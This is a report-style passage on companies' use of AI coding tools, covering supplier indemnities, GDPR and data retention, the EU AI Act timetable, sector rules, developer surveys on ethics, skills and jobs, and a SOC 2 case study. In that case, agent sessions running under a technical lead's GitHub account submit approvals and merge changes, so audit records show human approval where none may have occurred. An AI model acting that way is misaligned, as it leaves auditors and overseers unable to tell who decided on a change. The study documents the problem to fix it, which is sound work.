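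Labels on generated code help auditors decide where to look, and can support a later claim to own the parts that people wrote. Among the 83 respondents who knew of a documentation process, 49 said it recorded the use of a tool, 36 the prompt and 27 the whole exchange. Only a record of the whole exchange comes close to showing what the person contributed. In a small survey about rules for AI use in open-source projects, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that five developers wanted projects to regulate AI use, citing copyright, licence violations and ethics, while another preferred shared values to outside rules. One who worried about licensing said it was unclear what licence generated code has. Labels also depend on developers being honest about their AI use, and *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* warns that counts based on what people disclose probably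 understate it.

### When a supplier will pay

Some suppliers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims over the tool's output. Treude found that OpenAI offers this to enterprise customers but excludes those who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its citation, filtering or safety features. A company could therefore lose its cover if a developer turns off a filter because it keeps blocking useful suggestions. The indemnity also excludes features that OpenAI labels as beta.

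Other terms put the risk on the customer. JetBrains requires users to cover claims that arise from their inputs and outputs, and Replit and Cursor have similar clauses about use of their services. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. Companies usually sign commercial contracts, which can be more generous, so these clauses matter most to developers who do company work on personal accounts. Few of these developers have probably noticed the clauses, since only 52 of the 497 respondents in the survey by Stalnaker and colleagues who had made AI part of their work always read a tool's terms in full.

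Sharma and colleagues found the exclusions in suppliers' indemnities so broad that they advise most firms to assume that the indemnities do not cover them. Almost all the indemnities they read excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other suppliers' products. If the customer's own input leads to an infringement, the customer may have to compensate the supplier. A company that wants to rely on an indemnity would have to forbid its developers to edit generated code, which developers routinely do.

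This reading may be too pessimistic. If a copyright claim concerns lines that the tool copied and nobody changed, the customer could argue that its changes elsewhere in the code are irrelevant. Whether this argument succeeds would depend on the wording of the contract, and companies have little experience of claiming on these indemnities. Even a successful claim may take a long time to pay out, and an indemnity doesn't replace a function that the company has to remove from its product.

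Sharma and colleagues propose a framework, DevLicOps (development, licensing and operations), that uses indemnities as a backup and sets stricter checks for more important code. Under the framework, prototypes need labels and a review before anyone reuses them in a product. Software that gives a company its competitive advantage needs frequent scans, manual audits and perhaps a model trained only on the company's own code. They base the framework on practice at large firms and conversations with IT professionals, but report no test of whether it reduces infringements.

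## Data protection, sector rules and audit evidence

Regulatory compliance, the second most common worry in the Polish pilot, covers several different obligations. Data-protection law limits what a company may send to the supplier of a coding tool. The EU's AI Act mostly concerns the products a team builds and places few obligations on a team that only uses such a tool. Customers and auditors also want proof that somebody checked each change before its release.

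### What leaves a developer's machine

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent why an order failed. The agent's program runs on her laptop, but the model usually runs on the supplier's computers, so the program sends her question there along with whatever it has read while looking for the answer. If it opened a log file containing customers' names and addresses, it sends those too, even though she never pasted them anywhere.

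Anthropic's *Data usage* describes these transfers for the coding agent Claude Code. Prompts and answers travel encrypted to Anthropic or to the cloud company through which the customer buys the model. The program also saves a readable transcript of each session on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. If the developer uses the feedback command to report a problem, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. In the web version, the agent works on a copy of the repository on a machine that Anthropic manages.

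Buying a model through a cloud provider does not always keep the data within that provider's systems. For example, requests to Anthropic's models through Microsoft's Foundry service go on to Anthropic's own systems.

The account determines how long the supplier keeps the data and whether it may train a model on them. The last row of this table comes from a separate page, Anthropic's *Zero data retention*.

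| Claude Code account | May Anthropic train on the data? | How long does Anthropic keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plan, training setting on | Yes | 5 years |
| Personal plan, training setting off | No | 30 days |
| Business plan or direct access for programs | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days |
| Enterprise plan with zero retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not after the answer, with exceptions |

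GitHub also treats personal and business plans differently. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained models on data from Copilot's personal plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The change does not affect the Business and Enterprise plans. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the data include prompts, suggestions, pieces of code, file names and repository structure, and that GitHub may share them with Microsoft but not with outside model suppliers.

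Two developers on the same team can therefore send the same function to the same tool under opposite terms. A company cannot opt out on behalf of developers who use personal accounts, and it may not know who they are.

### From banning tools to choosing accounts

Companies first responded to leaks by banning the tools, as Samsung did in 2023. That November, Samsung introduced Gauss, its own family of models, which included a coding assistant for its developers. Running the tool itself kept its code in-house, but few firms can afford to do this.

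More recent restrictions often apply to the account rather than the tool. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only under university-managed licences. Staff may use a personal plan for such code only if they have opted out of model training and obtained written approval in advance. The rule would also suit a software company, since it lets developers use the tool they want under a contract.

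### Who answers for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Source code contains little of it, but log files and test data often include some, and a repository's history records the name and email address of everyone who committed a change. The GDPR does not protect the rest of the code. If a developer sends a secret pricing formula outside the company, the company may have exposed a trade secret or broken a client's confidentiality agreement.

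Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The online shop is the controller of its order log. Under a business contract, the tool's supplier is normally the shop's processor, and Article 28 says the contract must require the supplier to follow the shop's instructions, keep the data confidential, and delete or return it when the service ends.

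If a supplier uses the log to improve its own models, Article 28 treats it as a controller rather than a processor, because it is using the data for its own purpose. The shop would then have given its customers' data to another company for that company's benefit, and would need a legal basis for doing so. The supplier's promise not to train on the log therefore matters legally. With a personal account, the shop usually has no contract with the supplier.

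Personal data may leave the European Economic Area only with a recognised form of protection, such as a European Commission decision that the destination country protects data adequately, or Commission-approved standard contract clauses. This requirement can apply even when the data is stored on a server in Frankfurt, because access by the supplier's staff from outside the area can also count as a transfer.

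Business contracts answer these duties with a fairly standard set of safeguards, each of which leaves something open:

| Duty | Usual safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the controller's instructions | No training on customer data | Material that developers choose to send as feedback |
| Keep data no longer than necessary | Short or zero retention | Transcripts on developers' machines, and sessions the supplier flags |
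| Protect data sent abroad | Hosting in a chosen region | Access from other countries, and features that run elsewhere |
| Keep data secure | A model on the company's own machines | The company must secure it, and the model is usually weaker |

### When zero retention ran into safety monitoring

Zero retention means the supplier processes a prompt, returns an answer and stores neither. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code to qualifying enterprise customers and switches it on separately for each organisation. It does not cover developers who sign in with personal accounts, but administrators can force logins into the company's organisation. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage rules, it may still keep the contents for up to two years.

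In June 2026, zero-retention agreements stopped covering Anthropic's strongest models. The company launched Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it could keep business customers' conversations for 30 days. According to Anthropic, the condition applied even to customers who had already agreed zero retention, including those who reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers could not avoid it by switching cloud companies, because these policies apply wherever a customer buys the model, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

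Anthropic had required data retention so that it could detect misuse, such as attempts to hack another company. Customers objected that they could hardly use the best models on sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under a September compromise, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud and set the retention period (The Stack, *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*). OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

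In late November, the Fable models still required data retention by default, and customers with zero retention could use them only if a separate policy allowed it. The performance loss for customers without access was modest, since Claude Opus 5.5, which remained available under zero retention, scored less than four points below Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. A company that has to run an open model on its own machines gives up far more performance.

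The episode's effect on approvals matters more. A compliance department that had approved Claude Code in May because of zero retention would have had to review it again in June and September. At a company like the German car maker Dinoco, where approval was already a bottleneck, developers could have spent much of the year waiting.

### What the AI Act asks of a team that uses a coding tool

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices to minimal or no risk. Suggesting a function for a web shop is not on the Commission's list of high-risk uses, so a team using a coding assistant for this has few duties under the Act.

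The main duty is AI literacy, meaning that staff know enough about AI to use it sensibly. The EU AI Act originally required companies that use AI systems in their work, which it calls deployers, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this in July. Deployers must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, suited to people's knowledge and the setting, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

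The legal requirement is modest and does not include a certificate, but some companies in the interviews would have struggled to meet it, since none of the three German ones taught its software teams to use the tools. An hour's training on what Copilot gets wrong and what not to paste into it would probably help a lot.

A company can face stricter rules because of how it uses a coding tool's data. The Commission counts AI tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses. If a manager feeds a coding agent's logs into an AI system that scores developers' performance, the scoring system may well be high-risk even if the agent is not.

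The AI Act also leaves data-protection law unchanged, and the 2026 amendment repeats this. Classifying a tool as low-risk under the Act therefore does not permit a company to send customer data to it.

### When the product itself is high-risk

The position is very different for a company that builds a high-risk system, such as AI software that sorts job applications, which is one of the Commission's examples. The company is a provider, and the Act requires it to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product.

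These duties depend on the product's purpose, so a payroll program with no AI in it does not become high-risk because a coding agent wrote it. If the team uses an agent to write the recruitment software, though, the technical documentation may have to mention it. Annex IV of the Act requires that documentation to describe how the provider developed the system, including any third-party tools and how the provider used them. On a natural reading, this covers a coding agent that wrote large parts of the system, but it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that completed a few lines.

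The 2026 amendment narrowed one route into the high-risk category, under which AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Union, a component whose only purpose is to assist users, improve performance or add convenience does not perform a safety function, and being built into a regulated product does not by itself make it a safety component. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

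### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more. This is the timetable as it stands in December 2026:

| Date | What applies | Whom it concerns in a software company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and the duty on AI literacy | Every team that uses AI at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | Suppliers of the models behind coding tools |
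| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency | Mainly providers of AI systems that talk to people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, and end of a grace period for marking generated content | Providers of generative systems, and for the ban also users |
| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Companies that build or use such systems |
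| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Makers of medical devices, for example |

A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply is exempt from them until its maker significantly changes the design. For systems that public authorities use, this exemption ends in August 2030. A team that can rebuild a feature in an afternoon with coding agents is more likely to make a significant design change and lose the exemption, perhaps without consulting the legal department.

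Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, so the standards turn general duties into requirements an engineer can test. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. A company planning a recruitment product now has just under a year to comply and does not yet know most of the tests it will face.

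Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. This is largely fair for makers of such systems, but teams that only use coding tools do see a real change, because the literacy duty, the Act's main requirement for them, is now softer.

### How ready companies feel

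Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, asked people in AI projects how prepared their organisations were for the Act. They interviewed ten experts, mostly based in Germany, then ran an online survey that closed on 11 March 2026 with 15 respondents. Each respondent accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the results are best read as counts rather than percentages.

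Fourteen of the 15 respondents thought the Act was at least rather important to their organisation or project, but only one organisation had fully implemented the Act's requirements and was monitoring them. Twelve worried about legal liability if they failed to comply. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their legal obligations. Respondents usually did this with a checklist, a table or a wiki page, and nobody had yet built compliance checks into the automated tests that run on each change. One respondent said the main challenge was finding the capacity for this work under daily delivery pressure.

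The five respondents who worked on high-risk systems rated their organisations' readiness at 40 out of 100, while the other ten rated theirs at 60. With groups this small, two or three unusual answers could produce the gap. Alternatively, people who have to apply the rules may see more clearly what is missing.

The survey mainly covered AI systems that companies build and agents that the researchers hope to develop for checking requirements against the law, so it offers little evidence about coding assistants. However, seven of the 15 respondents wanted the agents to run in-house or within their own region to meet GDPR expectations, and companies seek the same safeguards for code. The respondents answered before the amendment passed, when the high-risk rules were still due in August 2026, so some of the urgency has probably faded.

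### Banks, connected products and safety-certified software

In some industries older or more specific rules affect coding tools more than the AI Act does.

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU have been subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the DORA research programme) since January 2025. The Act requires firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems in a controlled way, and its detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who requested and made it. That independence becomes hard to demonstrate when agents both make and approve changes. Firms must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the contracts must specify where the supplier stores and processes data. A coding agent bought as a cloud service probably belongs in that register, which will not include developers'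 personal ChatGPT accounts.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, from smart doorbells to desktop programs. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's security regardless of who or what wrote the code, and it must check the outside components it builds in, including open-source ones. If a doorbell maker's coding agent adds an obscure library to save twenty lines of code, the company must vet that library. If the product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting this law's cybersecurity requirements counts towards meeting those of the AI Act.

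For software in aircraft, cars and similar machines, the deciding rule is about the tools used to develop it. The aviation standard DO-178C requires a team to qualify any tool that replaces or shortens a required step if nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that it works as specified. The car industry's ISO 26262 requires teams to assess whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely they would be to catch it.

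A model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to qualify, which stopped the safety-regulated company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study from using its experimental system. But a team can avoid qualification by checking generated code exactly as it would check a colleague's. The standards therefore allow coding assistants, but they don't let teams save effort by checking the code less.

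### Separation of duties at a fintech start-up

Some compliance work comes from customers rather than the law. SOC 2, for example, is an audit standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Technology suppliers use the resulting report to show business customers how they protect data, and a customer may refuse to sign a contract without it.

Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, was preparing for such an audit in autumn 2026. Its platform reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts a credit memo for analysts, and prospective clients had asked how it protected those documents. Its technical lead describes the preparation in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026).

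SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 expects a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but does not specify that two people must be involved. Bashi AI chose to meet it by requiring someone other than the author to approve each pull request before it was merged into the main code.

Code review can apply separation of duties, an old accounting principle. The clerk who enters a payment should not also approve it, because one person's mistake or theft could then go unnoticed. In software, one developer writes the change and another approves it. GitHub records which account approved which version of the code and when, and an auditor reading that record assumes that a person gave the approval.

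That assumption did not hold at Bashi AI. The technical lead ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all through the lead's own GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, while others reviewed colleagues' pull requests, submitted approvals or merged changes.

Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the sessions. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026 the team merged 786 pull requests, of which 657 (84%) were associated with agents because they carried a marker or came from the lead's account. The approval rule applied to everyone from 3 October. In the following two weeks, 263 changes entered the main code, excluding automatic library updates, and all had an approval from an account other than the author's.

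| Whose approval the merge rested on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's account, normally an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's account | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's account, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Only the lead's account, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, no marker | 14 |

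The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person's account approving another person's work.

### Why the record cannot show who decided

Approving a change involves reading it, deciding whether to accept it, and submitting the decision. GitHub records the account used to submit the decision, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted it, but neither source shows who made it.

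For some of the 71 merges, the lead had made the decision and a session passed it on. For others, the lead had left the decision to a session with instructions to review the change critically. The two cases look identical in GitHub, and Manji kept no list of which was which. The paper therefore reports only that nobody can establish whether a human approved any particular one of the 71 changes.

The other 192 merges may not all have been human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One of the two engineers said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post. That engineer said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The other said they read more. The two engineers rated how well they knew whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request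 at 2 and 3 out of 5.

GitHub's record also omits conditions that reviewers attach to their approvals. One engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", and GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals.

Manji expects an auditor to look at changes that reached customers and to assume the technical lead personally approved them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers. The paper proposes telling the auditor about the practice and backing each approval with a record that someone with authority took responsibility for the decision. That record would have to come through a channel that agents cannot use, since a note that an agent could have written proves little. Bashi AI also plans to give its agents separate identities and to count only approvals from named people. It had done neither three days after the study ended, and no auditor has yet assessed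 its evidence.

The study covers one small team, and the person who wrote it also directed the agents and manages the two engineers who answered the questions. Another company's share could be far from 27%, but the underlying problem will arise wherever agents use people's accounts. It may also affect research. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review had already fallen. If agents wrote some of the reviews posted from people's accounts, the true share would be even lower.

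Data protection and audit evidence also conflict here. Manji could tell which approvals agents had submitted only because the transcripts were still on the lead's machine. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days by default, so those from before 14 September were gone, although the repository dated from July. Auditors often ask about changes made many months earlier. If a company's supplier retained no data and its laptops deleted transcripts by default, it would have no transcripts to show them. A company that kept every transcript would be storing whatever customer data the agents had read. A short note written at the time, recording who made the decision, would avoid both problems.

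## Ethical concerns: what practitioners mean by them

In the Polish pilot, 52.2% of respondents selected "ethical concerns", but the published figures don't show what they meant. Some may have objected that models were trained on other people's code without permission, while others may have feared that trainees would never learn to find bugs. Studies in which people could explain their answers suggest that objections to AI companies and to energy use lead some people to refuse the tools, while responsibility for mistakes limits which tasks people hand over. Worries about jobs, skills and pressure from employers are also common, but most people who have them seem to keep using the tools.

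### What people say when they can explain

The clearest count comes from *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 868 responses from scientists who write programs for their research. The responses were collected in July and August 2025. People who had never tried generative AI for programming, or didn't use it regularly, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Two researchers sorted these answers into themes, and some answers fell under several.

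Ethics came up in 45 answers (21%), the same number as the wish to stay self-reliant as a programmer. Having no need for the tools (42), finding them inefficient (41) and finding them inaccurate (40) followed so closely that the order means little. The researchers then divided the ethical answers further:

| Ethical reason for not using the tools | Answers |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 25 |
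| Practices of AI companies, including how they train models | 24 |
| General mistrust of AI systems | 13 |
| Generated code making software worse | 5 |
| Use of AI as a breach of professional standards | 5 |
| Programmers in general losing their skills | 2 |

The numbers add up to 74, so the average objector gave more than one ethical reason. If a tool's supplier switched to clean electricity, an objector might still refuse to use it because of its training data. The mistrust group overlaps with concerns about accuracy, since the example O'Brien and colleagues give is a complaint that machine learning "has serious limitations". Some people who tick "ethical concerns" in other surveys may mean something similar.

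No row in the table concerns lost jobs, liability for mistakes or pressure from employers. The sample may explain this, because 809 of the 868 respondents worked in higher education and only 13 in the private sector. A doctoral student can probably turn down a tool more easily than an employee whose manager counts pull requests. The respondents were also a convenience sample, almost entirely from the United States. In the survey of software workers by Giray and colleagues, non-users seldom gave such reasons.

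People who build software for a living mention other worries. Storer (2025), in *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*, describes eight interviews of about 90 minutes that the DORA research programme held with development professionals. The interviewers asked about any concern other than accuracy and sorted the answers into 11 categories. At least half of the participants raised each of these five:

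- data privacy (five people)
- loss of their own coding skills (five)
- job losses (four)
- malicious use, such as AI-written phishing messages (four)
- effects on the culture of software development, including who gets credit for a good solution (four)

The list of ethical concerns does not include energy use. Eight interviews can't show how common any concern is, but they show that a single questionnaire option for ethical concerns can cover very different worries. Some participants worried about privacy even though their employers' contracts ruled out training on company data. One suspected that a supplier could reword its terms. Suppliers changed some terms in 2026, although GitHub's new training rule did not apply to its business plans.

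At Microsoft, 30% of product managers who did not supervise others had ethical concerns about using generative AI. Product managers decide what a software team should build and connect its work with customers and the business. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) received 885 survey responses from product managers at the company between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15. When asked to elaborate, people mentioned bias they didn't know how to correct, effects on the environment, loss of skill, being replaced by AI and fewer chances to grow. Fewer than 1% of the group used the tools less than once a month, so nearly everyone with ethical concerns was still using them.

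### Use of other people's code

One scientist surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues called training AI "basically theft". It is up to the courts to decide whether training on public code infringes copyright, but many developers object simply because nobody asked permission from the people who wrote the code.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, asked what "ethically sourced", a term borrowed from the coffee and clothing trades, should mean for code. They asked respondents to define it before showing them any criteria. Fifteen of the 32 people mentioned licensing or copyright, eight mentioned the environment and six mentioned consent. Three wanted payment for the people who wrote the training code.

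Six respondents had asked for their own code to be removed from the Stack, a large public collection of openly licensed code used to train several models. Code stays in the collection unless its owner opts out. Three of the six wanted an opt-in system instead, with models trained only on code that developers had offered. One would apply this to code under the permissive MIT licence too, because developers had chosen that licence before large language models were common.

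The disagreement is about what an open licence permits. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and some argue that this permission also covers training. Objectors answer that nobody can consent to a use they couldn't have foreseen. Asking every owner for consent would also be very hard, because training sets draw on millions of repositories and many owners leave no contact details. Xu and colleagues suggest that owners adopt licences that forbid AI training, and that AI developers and others who collect code build a system for recording consent.

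After going through the criteria, 22 of the 32 respondents said no existing code model met them, seven said some partly did, and two said yes. StarCoder and OLMo 2 were named as meeting the criteria, but both were trained on the Stack, so they have the same consent problem. Claims of ethical training are also hard to uphold for image generators. Adobe advertised its Firefly model as trained on ethical sources, and Bloomberg later reported that about 5% of the training data came from another image generator.

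This disapproval did not keep people from using the models. Twenty-five of the 32 used code models at least weekly, so at least 15 people regularly used models they judged to fall short. When respondents ranked what they would least like to give up for an ethical model, accuracy came first. The most common answer, chosen by nine people, was that they could accept a loss of up to 10%, although Xu and colleagues write that most could. Five would accept no loss. Two others said they did not care about sources as long as the code worked.

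The sample is a poor guide to company developers. Of the 32 respondents, 21 were researchers and only five were software developers. Invitations went to people who had written related papers, to mailing lists and to social media, and about 3% of people replied. The reply rate was 12% among those who had opted out of the Stack, so people with this grievance make up nearly a fifth of the sample. Completing the questionnaire also changed respondents' answers. Eighteen said at first that they had no personal experience of ethical sourcing problems, but only 12 still said so after rating the criteria.

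### Energy use

Energy use is the most common ethical reason in the scientists' survey, appearing in 25 of the 210 explanations (12%) for not using the tools. One respondent wrote that the harm wasn't worth "the small amount of time they would save me". This person might decide differently if a tool saved them a day rather than a few minutes. Saving more time wouldn't give someone who thinks the training was theft a reason to reconsider.

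None of these surveys measured how much electricity developers' use of AI consumes, so they can't show whether the worry is proportionate. An agent that works for half an hour probably uses far more energy than an assistant that completes a line, because it calls its model many times. Generated code also uses energy whenever it runs, and Xu and colleagues cite research in which it generally ran longer and used more energy than human solutions to the same problems. This hardly matters for a script that runs once, but an online shop may run its price calculation millions of times a day.

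Suppliers can partly address the environmental concern by building data centres where the electricity is cleaner or by buying renewable power. An individual developer can only choose another supplier or stop using the tool. Inside companies, the concern seems to cause unease more than refusal. The Microsoft product managers who mentioned the environment worked in a group where almost everyone used the tools.

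### Loss of skill

Five of Storer's eight participants feared that relying on AI would weaken their coding skills, and 45 scientists gave a similar worry as a reason for avoiding the tools. Two randomised experiments in 2026 tested whether people learn less when AI helps them:

| | Shen and Tamkin | Bergh and Vassar |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 developers | 55 computer science students |
| Task | Two exercises with a Python library new to them | Three short programs in the language C |
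| Help for the AI group | A chat assistant running GPT-4o | ChatGPT-4.5 |
| Help for the other group | No AI | Web search without generative AI |
| Result of the work | About the same speed | Code scores of 89% with AI, 69% without |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 50% with AI, 67% without | 41% with AI, 53% without |
| Quiz after 48 hours | None | 39% with AI, 52% without |

In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, developers had up to 35 minutes to learn Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, either with or without AI. They all then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It also finished the task about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the quiz gap was largest on questions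 about finding errors, a skill that reviewers of generated code need. The result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells coding tools.

Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording to see where the difference came from. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which the researchers think helped them learn. In the AI group, people who asked for explanations, or only asked about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those who let the assistant write or repair the code averaged between 24% and 39%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, warns that these subgroups are too small to be reliable evidence; the heaviest delegators numbered only four. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and curious people might have learned more with any tool.

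The harm doesn't seem confined to beginners. *Vibe Coding* describes its participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. Some of those years may have been at school or university. The group without AI may have started with a slight advantage, since a few more of its members had used similar Python tools before.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found that students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs than students who didn't, but remembered less about them. Both groups forgot very little over the next 48 hours, so the students with AI had learned less during the task rather than forgotten faster afterwards. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python that found no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

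These experiments lasted about an hour and tested new knowledge, so they can't show whether a developer with 15 years' experience loses skills she already has. The best-known evidence of that kind of loss comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

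Developers may also be learning in fewer ways, although AI is not clearly the cause. In a poll by Stack Overflow (2026), 7% of respondents used eight or more learning resources, compared with 9% in 2025 and about 49% in 2024. People who didn't use AI also used fewer resources than before. Stack Overflow adjusted the 2024 answers to match later questions, so some of the drop after 2024 may come from the change in wording.

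One reply to the worry is that some of these skills may stop mattering. Many of Storer's participants feared failing a job interview in which they had to write code without help, but employers may stop holding such interviews. The argument is weaker for finding errors, because people still have to judge whether generated code is right. Another reply is to change the tools, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes a separate agent that explains things to developers as they work, but only when it seems useful. The fear stops some learners from using AI, while working developers more often seem to keep using it despite the worry.

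### Jobs

According to CyberMaterial, web developers in a 2026 survey of 7,258 people ranked job losses as the top AI risk, yet 74% called AI tools integral to their work and 64% felt more productive. People who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in such a survey, according to an announcement of the results reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. Junior staff seem especially anxious. In a study reported by Hale (2026) in *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*, they feared for their long-term careers.

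The four people who raised job losses in Storer's interviews did not think their own jobs were at risk, and mostly attributed the concern to headlines. In the Polish pilot, job insecurity rose with employers' plans to invest in AI, so a company's announcements may affect job insecurity as much as the capabilities of its tools.

There is much less evidence on actual employment. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that about 70% of respondents had jobs, similar to other recent years. But the survey would miss graduates who never found a first job and stopped visiting the site, and it predates much of the spread of coding agents.

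Stack Overflow's 2026 figures look more dramatic, with the share of respondents who work alone more than doubling in a year. The results page presents this as people finding freedom in self-employment, but the company's blog post says the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. If so, many of the additional people working alone were probably already self-employed and now either work without colleagues or describe their work differently. The increase is therefore weak evidence that people found freedom in self-employment or that they were laid off.

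Coding bootcamps, which train people for entry-level jobs, have shrunk sharply, according to *Vibe Coding*. When the bootcamp Momentum Learning closed in April 2024, a co-founder blamed AI's effect on entry-level coding jobs. The founder of a failing business has reason to blame outside causes, but a fall in entry-level hiring would hurt bootcamps first.

The more hopeful evidence is mostly about people who already have skills. Four in ten developers said in 2025 that AI had widened their career opportunities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026). *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,725 people with hiring experience in the UK and the US compared invented CVs. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. This shows that having AI skills gives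 a candidate an advantage over others, but not that companies are hiring more people. The advantage would disappear if every applicant learned the same skills.

Fear of losing their jobs can make developers use AI slightly less. Storer notes that the DORA research programme had earlier found that developers who were aware of possible job losses trusted AI less and used it less. The same fear may also lead people to use the tools, if they think refusing would make them the first to be dismissed.

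In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 33% of respondents were unhappy at work and 22% were happy. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, connects rising burnout with growing distrust of what AI may do to jobs. But most of the Stack Overflow respondents viewed AI tools favourably, so developers can like the tools and still be unhappy at work.

### Who answers for mistakes

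The Microsoft product managers readily gave AI low-risk work, such as formatting documents or summarising meetings. They hesitated to use it for specifications, which tell developers what to build, and journey maps, which describe how customers use a product. One wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Another had let AI write a newsletter but still felt accountable for it, because it went out under their name and any mistakes would reflect on them.

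Their reason is that only people can face consequences. One product manager said that a person who makes a terrible mistake can go to jail, whereas an AI "doesn't care". It follows that someone must remain accountable, but not that this person has to do the work, since managers answer for reports that their staff write. But the employee who wrote the report also answers for it and can lose a bonus or a job, which is a reason to be careful. When a tool writes the report, the person who sends it bears all the risk.

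This concern therefore limits the use of generative AI more than it prevents it, and the limit depends on how easily people can check the output. One product manager could not trust the output without a quick way to validate it, and many developers told Stack Overflow much the same. People do a task themselves when a mistake would have serious consequences and checking the result would take nearly as long as doing the work. Better tests would therefore ease this concern, even though it looks purely moral.

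One product manager, a former journalist, refused to dilute a personal writing voice, and others saw specifications and strategy as the thinking part of their job. These people would probably keep doing this work themselves even if AI's output were perfect.

Ulloa and colleagues drew on interviews and written comments, so their account explains how people decide but not how many decide that way. They also studied product managers rather than developers. Among those who did not supervise others, 67% knew of ethical issues such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% regularly acted on them.

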